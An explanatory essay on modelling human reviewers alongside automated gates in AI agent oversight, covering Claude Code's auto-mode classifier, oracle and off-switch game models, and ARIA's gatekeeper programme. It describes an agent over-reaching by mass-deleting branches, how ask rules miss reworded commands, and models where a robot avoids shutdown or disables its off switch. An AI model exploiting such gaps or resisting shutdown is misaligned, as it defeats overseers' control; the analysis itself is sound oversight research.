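# Whether the human role in AI safety pipelines can be formalised alongside automated gatekeepers

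## What do an automated gate and a human reviewer each do in an AI safety pipeline?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can send an email, delete a file or move money. Because some of these actions are irreversible, developers often add a check before the agent's proposed action is carried out. An automated gatekeeper, or gate, is software that examines a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or escalates it, which means referring it to a person, the reviewer. A hybrid pipeline is a decision process with at least one gate and at least one reviewer. It is one form of "human in the loop", the general name for arrangements in which a person's input helps determine whether or how a system acts.

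Such arrangements also exist outside AI agents. The Alan Turing Institute's *Human-in-the-Loop Safeguards* gives examples from medicine, lending and hiring: a physician reviews a diagnostic model's recommendation before treatment, an underwriter takes over when an applicant appeals a refused loan, and a recruiter checks a hiring algorithm's proposed rejections of candidates from underrepresented groups. In each case, a condition set in advance, such as low confidence, high risk or a sensitive context, determines when the person steps in. The person's task and the standard they must meet are usually much less clearly defined.

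### The gate as a function

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical theory of safety checks for tool-using agents, defines a gate as a computable map with three inputs. They are the history of actions already carried out, the action now proposed, and a list of scores between 0 and 1 from automated judges, each score estimating whether the action breaks a particular rule. Ray's gate can allow the action, block it or substitute another. With escalation in place of substitution, the gate is a function

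g : H × A × [0,1]^m → {allow, block, escalate}

where H is the set of possible histories, A the set of possible actions and m the number of judges. The history has to be there because some rules concern sums and sequences. One of Ray's examples is an assistant that may transfer money up to a daily cap for each recipient. Ten transfers can each fall below the cap and together exceed it, and a gate that looks only at the current request has no way to enforce the rule.

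Several engineering designs use the three-way output directly. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes, as a draft standard, an admission check that computes a risk score and compares it with two thresholds. Low scores pass, high scores fail, and scores in between are escalated. *Faramesh* (2026), a control system for agents, can permit, defer or deny an action. Only permitted actions run, and a deferred action is suspended until a further signal arrives, such as human approval.

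Judges make mistakes, and these have standard measures. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that get through, the catch rate is the share that the gate stops, and the two sum to one. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated | Total |
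|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 874 | 19 | 57 | 950 |

The gate lets 5 of the 50 harmful actions through unseen, or 10 per cent, and blocks 19 of the 950 harmless ones, or 2 per cent. But 67 actions are still waiting for the reviewer. If the reviewer stops 8 of the 10 harmful ones and wrongly refuses 19 of the 57 harmless ones, the whole pipeline misses 7 harmful actions in 50 (14 per cent) and blocks 38 harmless ones in 950 (4 per cent). In general:

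pipeline miss rate = share of harmful actions the gate allows + (share it escalates × reviewer's miss rate on escalated cases)

The last factor depends on the reviewer, so measuring the gate can't determine it. A designer also can't safely estimate it from the reviewer's record on ordinary work, because the gate selects which cases to escalate, and those are probably harder than average.

Ray's theorems do not cover this factor. Ray discusses human escalation in a brief remark and proves no separate theorem about it. Escalation fits the theory if the reviewer is an oracle (an outside source of answers) whose approvals never turn a compliant history into a violation, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer's miss rate is zero. Other researchers want gates that require a proof of safety instead of a score. This changes what the gate can guarantee, but someone must still decide what "safe"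 should mean.

### Where the person can stand

A person can do more than judge escalated cases. Before the system runs, a person can write its rules, such as which commands must never execute or how much it may spend. A person can also approve each action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, describes this as a pause before every potentially consequential step, and contrasts it with escalation triggers, which let the agent run alone until it meets a risk signal such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. A person can also monitor a running system and stop it if necessary, like an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. Afterwards, a person can audit the system by reading its logs daily or weekly and changing its settings.

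Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that these are roles rather than individuals. In their example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its wrong outputs and reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain it. The radiologist therefore has a role in both the task and its oversight.

The usual terms for the human role are "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which have a long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. An in-the-loop weapon needs a human command before it uses force. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report described on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that do so without any human input. The terms have since spread to civilian policy. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* lists human-in-the-loop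 and human-on-the-loop among its approaches to oversight, along with "human-in-command", which means authority over whether and how to use the system.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after a pilot decides to launch it. There is a human in the loop if it includes the launch decision, but not if it covers only the missile's guidance. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, concludes that the concept suited simple, linear systems and has now "outlived its usefulness".

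*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but defines them causally instead of spatially. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. The causal test separates the two, because only the second computer acts when the reviewer is absent.

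In a hybrid pipeline, the reviewer's role in an escalated case depends on what happens if nobody approves the action in time. Under default-deny, the action fails, so the reviewer is in the loop. If the action goes ahead without approval, the reviewer is only on the loop. The reviewer is neither in nor on the loop for actions the gate allows by itself, unless someone is also monitoring them. So even if a pipeline "has a human in the loop", we may know almost nothing about the human role in a given action.

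The human role also depends on the reversibility window, which is the time within which someone can still stop or undo an action. Baum and Laux treat a weekly review as real-time oversight if the decisions take effect only after it, and as a correction of future behaviour if they have already taken effect. In their example of a self-driving car, emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust its trigger distance beforehand.

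### One action through Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a developer. In manual mode, the developer approves most actions one by one. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, handles the routine approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers in August 2026, after trials that compared the classifier with human testers.

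Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of November 2026, describes the checks that such a command now goes through, in a fixed order.

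The pipeline applies permission rules first. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule prompts the user to approve it, and an allow rule lets it run, with some exceptions. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. The rules match the command as written, so an ask rule for commands beginning with "git push" will not prompt the user if the same operation has an extra option before "push".

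If no rule decides the matter, read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory mostly pass without review. For example, the agent can list branches without review, but a command to delete them from a server goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. In the requests that Claude Code sends, Anthropic leaves out the results of earlier commands, because an attacker could have planted text in them, and the agent's own commentary, so that the agent cannot use it to persuade the classifier.

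Anthropic's configuration guide ranks the classifier's rules in four tiers. Hard denials apply regardless of what the user wants. Soft denials come next, and either a listed exception or the user's explicit request for the exact action can lift them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough. The classifier also blocks a mass deletion on the server if the user only asked it to "clean up old branches".

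When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason, in most sessions just the name of the rule, and continues working. It may find a safer route or ask the user, who can clear a soft denial by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. This approval normally covers one action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and manual approval returns. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users cannot change these thresholds. In a run with nobody present, there is no one to prompt, so the action does not run and the agent carries on. Claude Code also refuses the action by default if the classifier fails to give a verdict.

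Unlike the textbook function, the classifier can only allow or block an action. A case reaches the person through an ask rule, the count of blocks, or the agent's decision to raise it. In the last case, the software under supervision chooses which of its blocked actions to ask about. Users are notified of ordinary blocks and can look through a list of them, but a notification is easier to ignore than a prompt.

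Whether a person's instruction lasts also depends on where they give it. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier treats it as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long session. A deny rule against pushing stays in force.

Users combine this gate with their own review in different ways. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, where staff forbid recursive deletes in their settings beforehand. He leaves agents running overnight and audits the finished work in the morning, but goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent comments on a colleague's code.

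### Three meanings of "formalising the human role"

Auto mode specifies precisely when the user gets a prompt and what an approval does. It does not predict whether the user will read the prompt, and a threshold of three blocks does not determine who is responsible for a bad approval. "Formalising the human role" can mean specifying prompts and approvals, predicting whether users will read the prompts, or assigning responsibility, and these require different kinds of work.

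One way to formalise the human role is to specify its interface: the question put to the reviewer, the possible answers and the effect of each. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) does this for escalation. Its "escalate" operation takes the current execution state, the context of the case and the authority that will decide. It suspends the agent, which resumes only when one of a fixed set of responses arrives. This specification is as exact as any for the automated gate, but it is the same whether the authority is a human, another agent with more permissions or an external workflow.

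Another approach is to model the reviewer's behaviour, including errors, speed and fatigue. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, or telling a real signal from noise, which gives the reviewer a miss rate and a false alarm rate like the gate's. They add three preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer may not give the same answer to the same input all day, as a gate with fixed settings can. The Alan Turing Institute lists decision fatigue and excessive deference to the machine among the known weaknesses of human checkpoints. A model of the reviewer therefore needs the queue length and the time into the shift as inputs, as well as the case itself.

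The remaining sense is to state the reviewer's duty, meaning what they must do, with what authority, and what they answer for. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* has entries for authority, responsibilities, decision thresholds and escalation procedures. Baum and Laux count someone as a human overseer only if they are systematically prepared and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risk substantially. An engineer at the software company Gusto, who still checks production changes by hand, told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

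Success in one sense does not bring success in the others. A person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without thinking, has a perfectly specified interface but contributes no judgement. Baum and Laux would say that this person is in the loop but is not an overseer. People can also have good judgement but no authority over the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of the algorithm that the English exams regulator Ofqual used to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, however good its members' judgement was.

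Assigning duties can also create problems. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) separates role responsibility, the duties a person owes to others, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. It warns that simply requiring a human in the loop can create a mismatch between the two. The person is then held responsible for results they barely affected. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "scapegoating" and attributes part of it to technical designs that can fail in ways the human cannot control.

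## Can the human's part be written down as a mathematical object?

An oracle machine is a model of computation in which a program can query an outside source, called the oracle, and use its answers. The model specifies when the program queries the oracle and what it does with each answer, but not how the oracle arrives at its answers. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Maurice Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as the oracle. Other researchers treat the person as a player in a game, with preferences and limited attention.

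### The person as an oracle

An oracle machine, written T^•, has a work tape for its own calculations and an oracle tape for questions and answers. Its designer marks some of its states as oracle states. Whenever the machine enters one of them, the text w on the oracle tape instantly becomes f(w), where f is the function that represents the oracle. The machine then continues, and when it halts, its output is the text on the oracle tape.

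The dot in T^• is an empty slot for f. Until f is supplied, the machine defines a tree of possible computations for each input, with a branch for each possible answer to each question. A particular f selects one path through the tree. In a human-in-the-loop system, the developer writes T^•, which determines when the system consults the person and what follows from each answer, and the person supplies f.

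Some questions give the person no influence, because a program can ask for confirmation and then ignore the reply. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a real query, a question to the human whose answer can change which outputs remain possible. If Out(a) is the set of outputs that the machine can still reach after answer a, the question is real when

Out(a) ≠ Out(b) for some pair of answers a and b.

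The person may also answer any question with an emergency stop, written "!", which halts the machine with no output. This answer does not count in the test. If it did, almost any question would be real, because stopping always differs from continuing.

Whether a question is real depends on the rest of the computation. In one of the paper's examples, a machine must guess a number n, the sum of two unknown integers m and k. It asks whether m is even, then whether k is even. The answer about m rules out no value of n, so that question is not real. The answer about k then settles whether n is even, so that question is real. If the machine asked about k first, only the question about m would be real, although the two answers contribute equally. The number of real questions is therefore a poor guide to how much each answer matters.

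### Three classes of involvement

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop systems into three classes. In the table, x is the input and h is a calculation the machine does alone.

| Class | Real queries | Output | Matching notion in computability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | h(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine | Total function |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, as the last step | f(h(x)) | Many-one reduction |
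| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | T^f(x) | Turing reduction |

A total function has a value for every input, and in trivial monitoring that value does not depend on the person. A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. A many-one reduction allows one question and must return the answer unchanged, while a Turing reduction allows any number of questions, with further calculation between and after them.

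Letting a machine process an oracle's answer, even by one step, can change which problems it can solve. Suppose an oracle could tell whether any given program eventually halts, and we want to know whether a program runs forever. A machine that may process the answer can reverse it. No many-one reduction can do this, because the machine must return the oracle's answer unchanged.

The paper's main example is a route planner for a driver. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the planner returns one route, which the driver can take or ignore. Under endpoint action, the planner returns several routes with labels such as "fastest", "most fuel efficient" and "passes fuel stations regularly", and the driver completes the computation by picking one.

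Under involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner asks when the driver is travelling, calculates, asks when they need to arrive, calculates again, then asks about luggage and passengers. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so the planner can't ask them all at the start. The result may be something other than a driving route, such as a suggestion to take the train because of traffic or to travel on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

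Computability theorists usually call a Turing reduction weaker than a many-one reduction because it shows a less direct link between two problems. Chiodo and colleagues reverse the ranking because they hold the oracle, here the human, fixed. A system that may ask the same person repeatedly can solve at least as many problems as one that may ask only once. They also argue that each real query forces the system to present an intermediate step in terms a person can understand, which divides one large black box into several smaller ones. They therefore recommend aiming for more than trivial monitoring where possible. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure whether systems with more queries cause less harm.

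The three classes do not cover every system. For example, a system that makes one real query, processes the answer and then stops fits neither the endpoint action class nor the involved interaction class. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately leave out such intermediate cases to study the simplest and richest forms of involvement.

### Why the person need not be right or consistent

The model treats a person as a function but doesn't require them to always give the same answer or a correct one. Many of the questions that developers leave to people concern values or moral judgement, so they have no correct answer in the way a sum does. If a developer could predict the answer, they could program it and leave the person out.

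The function can also represent a person who answers the same question differently in the morning and the afternoon, provided its input includes the time of asking. Chiodo and colleagues cite a finding that radiologists judge prostate images more pessimistically later in the day. The function can also represent several people who take turns, or someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose their moral outlook. The function is "fixed" only in the sense that the developer has little or no control over it and must design around whatever it returns.

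The model is so permissive because it mainly describes T^•, the part the developer writes. It specifies where a person's answer enters and what each answer can change, but gives no reason to expect a good answer. Of the three meanings of "formalising the human role" in the previous section, it formalises the interface but not the reviewer's behaviour.

The model also assumes that the answer on the oracle tape came from the person. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove that a service can be sure of this only if a trusted component lies outside the agent's control, and that such a component is not always enough.

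### Why a system's class is hard to establish

A system's design shows that it consults a person. To prove that the system uses an endpoint action or an involved interaction, one must also show that no simpler arrangement would produce the same results. This must hold for every path through the tree, so an example of the system working as intended can't prove it.

No general method can determine whether a question is real for arbitrary programs. One can build a machine whose first question is real if and only if some other program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A small pipeline with a few possible answers is easier to check because a tester can follow every branch. But if a language model acts on the answer, the tester can only sample what the model might do next.

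Even a real query may add nothing of value. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a machine that asks the person "What is 1+1?", which it could work out by itself. They also consider a machine that does the opposite of what the person says, which passes the formal test because "yes" and "no" lead to different outputs. The test detects whether the person influences the output, but not whether the influence is in the direction they intended.

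A system can also look more interactive than it is. Suppose the route planner asks 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver prefers speed to efficiency, and does a small calculation after each. The 20 questions are computationally equivalent to one large question because none of them depends on earlier answers. The planner could instead work out the best route for each of the 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations of answers and present the whole list at the end.

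Answering twenty questions would take the driver a few minutes, while reading a million routes at one per second would take about twelve days without sleep. Chiodo and colleagues use the example to concede that people "do not operate like abstract oracles". The two are still equivalent because computability theory is about what a machine can compute at all, however long the oracle takes.

### Testing the model against a safety gate

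Suppose a gate escalates an agent's proposal to delete some files, and the reviewer can approve it or stop the process. Approval leads to the deletion. Refusal is the emergency stop, which produces no output and does not count. Only one output is possible, so the question put to the reviewer is not a real query, and the pipeline belongs to the lowest class, trivial monitoring.

Yet the purpose of a safety gate is to stop harmful actions. In the invented example in the previous section, the reviewer stopped eight of the ten harmful actions that the gate escalated. If each refusal ended the process, the reviewer did this without answering any real queries. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop is a crucial safety role, and they use "trivial" to describe the person's effect on the calculation. The ranking of the classes is therefore not a ranking of safety, and a reliable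 veto may be more useful in a gate than a long conversation with the reviewer.

Now suppose that a refusal sends the agent back to make another plan, such as archiving the files instead of deleting them. "Yes" still leads to deletion, but "no" now leads to a set of other possible outputs, so the same button has become a real query. If the agent keeps proposing plans until the reviewer accepts one, the pipeline is an involved interaction with no fixed limit on the number of questions. The class has changed because the developer changed the code that runs after "no", even if the reviewer's screen, knowledge and authority are exactly as before.

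This second design is common among agents. Claude Code's agent, for example, continues working after the automated classifier blocks an action. If a person's refusal worked the same way, asking that person would be a real query, though the refusal would not necessarily be more effective. The agent may replan and find another way to delete the same files, and the query would still count as real as long as other outcomes had also become possible.

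The classification also depends on where the computation ends, just as "in the loop" depends on which steps the loop includes. A refusal ends a computation that covers one proposed action, but it is only one of many steps in a computation that covers the whole session.

Baum and Laux's causal test distinguishes a mandatory sign-off from a limited time to veto, but Chiodo and colleagues' definitions class both as trivial monitoring. Their oracle always replies instantly, so the model has no natural way to represent a reviewer who is away. Adding a symbol for silence would not change the class, because the only possible output would still be the proposed action. The classification therefore does not distinguish default-deny from letting the action go ahead, although that difference may decide whether an unattended agent deletes files. A gate's specification has to state separately what happens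 when nobody answers.

### Time, fatigue and error

Chiodo and colleagues cover the limits of real people in a separate taxonomy of failures. It grew partly out of ethics consultations that one of them held with more than 25 AI startups between 2020 and 2022. Developers at these startups understood technical faults well but often dismissed other problems as "human error" that was not their responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues split that label into several categories and apply the taxonomy to a March 2018 collision in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian.

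| Failure category | Typical failures | In the 2018 collision |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | The software had no category for a jaywalking pedestrian and misclassified her for 4.1 seconds |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power to act, late notice | The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Human–machine interface | Incomprehensible outputs, poor training | The set-up allowed the driver to watch a video |
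| Human component | Fatigue, stress, excessive trust in the machine | The driver had been looking down for about six seconds |
| Exogenous circumstances | Unreasonable laws, outside pressures | Poor safety culture at the company |

The paper classes this car as trivial monitoring because touching the wheel or the brake switched off the self-driving mode, so the driver could in principle stop the car at any moment. But the warning left only about as much time as a human needs to react, and the driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. An oracle that answers instantly would have had ample time.

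The taxonomy is a checklist and does not change the mathematics of the oracle. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that some classes are more prone to certain failures, such as fatigue in trivial monitoring and a badly designed display in endpoint action. They give no probabilities, so a designer can't use the taxonomy to calculate how much a second reviewer or a longer time limit would help.

Oracle models of human judgement can include error and cost. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider an AI system that reports the result of a long computation involving many human judgements, such as whether every passage of a legal contract is correct. Asking a person for every judgement would be too expensive. They assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. They consider this reasonable for human judgement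 because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much.

Robustness makes spot checks possible. The AI system supplies the answers it claims the person would give. If its final result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of those answers must be false. If a checker asks the actual person k of the questions, chosen at random, the probability of missing every false answer is below (1 − ε)^k. When ε is 5 per cent, 60 questions bring this probability below 5 per cent, whether the computation involved a thousand judgements or a billion. The full protocols need further steps to confirm that the AI system has also stated the questions correctly.

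*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which the number of questions to the oracle depends only on ε. The protocol returns the AI system to an earlier saved state between questions, so its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. In the paper's experiment, a median of about 76 questions replaced as many as 67 million, though the oracle was an image classifier, not a person.

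Robustness is hardest to obtain at the gates where it matters most. If an irreversible deletion depends on one reviewer's approval, changing that answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing the question or by taking a majority vote among several people. This multiplies the work of each approval and helps only if the reviewers do not all make the same mistake.

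Another way to include inconsistency is to make each answer random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) represents human judgement as a stochastic oracle, which answers each question yes or no with some probability. Each reply is an independent draw, even when the question is the same, so repeating a question reveals the underlying probability, as repeated tosses reveal the bias of a coin.

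People are unlikely to behave this way, since someone who hears the same question twice can remember their first answer. The number of repetitions can also be very large. Holland and colleagues study a protocol for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge with limited resources. To settle a dispute, the judge samples the disputed step 192 d² log 100 times, where d is about 150 times a constant K that measures how sensitive the computation is to the oracle's answers. If K is 1, this is roughly 20 to 30 million samples, depending on the base of the logarithm. The formula is part of a proof and isn't meant as a practical workload, but it shows that the protocol assumes an oracle that can answer far more questions than a human reviewer could.

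### The person as a player in a game

An oracle has no aims, so the model can't explain why an agent would consult one. Game theory can explain this because it gives both sides something to gain or lose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a human to either let it proceed or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but is uncertain about U.

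Suppose the robot puts an 80 per cent probability on the action being worth +10 and a 20 per cent probability on −20 (the figures are invented). Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human stops every bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

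This human only approves or stops, so the arrangement would count as trivial monitoring under the oracle model. But in the example, the human doubles the expected value. The game captures this benefit because it assigns a value to stopping, which the oracle model treats as no output.

The benefit of waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human allows bad actions and stops good ones with the same probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting immediately only if e is below one third. The human must be more accurate if the robot is more confident. If the robot puts a 98 per cent probability on +10, acting immediately is worth 9.4, and waiting is better only if e is below about 4 per cent.

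Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact condition for a particular kind of fallible human, whom they call noisily rational. This person allows an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant and β measures how erratic the person is. With β at 5, the person wrongly allows an action worth −5 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −20 only about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it should wait when

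σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(C).

The left side multiplies the robot's uncertainty, σ², by E[π′(U)], the average rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. E[π′(U)] measures how well the person's decisions track value. On the right, Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and |μ| is the expected loss if they do so for no good reason. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the person is discerning. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

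The formula for π assumes, optimistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But a reviewer may well miss a disastrous command because it looks ordinary. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the need for this formula and for the normal distribution. It characterises the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

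The human's information matters as well as their rationality. In the original game, the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it is assisting a perfectly rational human. If the robot knows something the human does not, the human may reasonably decide to stop it and still be wrong. Reviewers are often in this position because the agent has usually read far more of the files than they have.

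A designer also can't secure deference simply by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has many actions to choose from. In their model, the human is also the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

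### When asking has a price

In the basic off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty and the game ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a sequence of decisions in which demands on attention do carry a penalty. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action. A control layer chooses either "play", which carries out the action, or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses "trust" or "oversee". If the choices are "ask" and "oversee", a review follows, which may keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

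The human therefore can't override the agent when it plays. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical and to isolate the agent's incentive to ask. In the hybrid pipelines described earlier, a separate gate can escalate an action whether or not the agent asks for review. The Oversight Game has no such gate, so its safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

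Overman and Bayati prove that if switching from "ask" to "play" at some step benefits the agent, it can't harm the human. The proof assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that when either player changes their own policy, their gain equals the change in a single function Φ. It also makes the ask-burden assumption, which is that the part of the human's value not included in Φ does not fall when the agent asks less. The switch therefore changes Φ by the agent's gain and does not lower the rest of the human's value, so if the agent gains, the human does not lose.

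The result depends on these assumptions. They hold automatically if the agent and the human share the same reward, but then anything that benefits one benefits the other by definition. The ask-burden assumption could fail for a reviewer who needs regular cases to stay in practice. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ from a shared reward by at most κ at each step. The human's loss is then at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ, so it allows a large loss even when the rewards differ only slightly at each step.

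A second theorem concerns a shared reward that penalises questions, reviews and unsafe actions. If some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, at least one such pair has the lowest possible penalty for questions and reviews, and neither player can lower that penalty by changing only their own policy without giving up safety. Someone must still specify which actions are unsafe.

In the first of two experiments, the agent had learned to cross a grid before the researchers placed lava on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the pair had no violations and intervened at about 28 per cent of steps, down from about half. The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. At risky points, the agent asked 99.4 per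 cent of the time and the overseer reviewed 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe points, they did so 3.9 and 2.7 per cent of the time.

The "human" in the second experiment was a language model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same reward as the agent. Whenever the agent asked and this overseer reviewed a risky step, the simulation guaranteed a safe transition, so the overseer could miss a danger only by failing to review the step. Later work on referral rules instead treats the reviewer as a classifier with its own error rates. The penalty for using the overseer's attention was also constant, however many questions the agent had already asked. In the grid experiment, each question carried a penalty of 0.1 and each review another 0.1, compared with 50 for a violation.

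## What can an automated gate prove, and what does it leave to a person?

A gate can require a certificate before it admits an action or a program, instead of scoring the risk. A certificate is finite, machine-checkable evidence, such as a proof, that the action or program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of acceptable behaviour.

### The gatekeeper of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

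Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid. The world model would describe how demand, generators and power lines respond to the system's commands. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year (an invented figure). The verifier would then have to show that the system stays below this limit in every situation the model allows. The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

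The case for this approach is that testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

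The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the world model leaves out how human operators react to an alarm, the grid may fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise. They also list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons AI is dangerous. A verifier can't close this gap because it checks the system only against the specification.

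The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, adopted the idea in 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" built with the most capable AI models. These would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A separate, formally verified proof-checker would check the certificates. Teams of humans would audit the mathematical models, so both people and machines had to be able to read the modelling language.

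Dalrymple also hoped to convince researchers worldwide that the plan could make superhuman AI safe within 15 years and would yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's economic value in the process. Rival developers might then find it rational to agree to follow the plan.

AI progress made parts of this plan outdated. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had become much less worthwhile to pay a dedicated team to develop capabilities that he expected general AI models to acquire soon anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, his successor as director, Ammann, moves the £18 million meant for that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the whole programme at £59 million and lists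 eight new cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million.

The engineering idea has survived in a narrower form. In an August 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. The AI works inside the container and produces software and a proof about it, and only the proven software leaves. The gate then has to check the finished software instead of everything the AI might do.

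Ammann expects machines to do more and more of the proving, and trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must "understand and audit carefully". The programme therefore funds tools that show an auditor edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a system could deliberate over acceptable risks. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

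### Why no rulebook can clear every safe program

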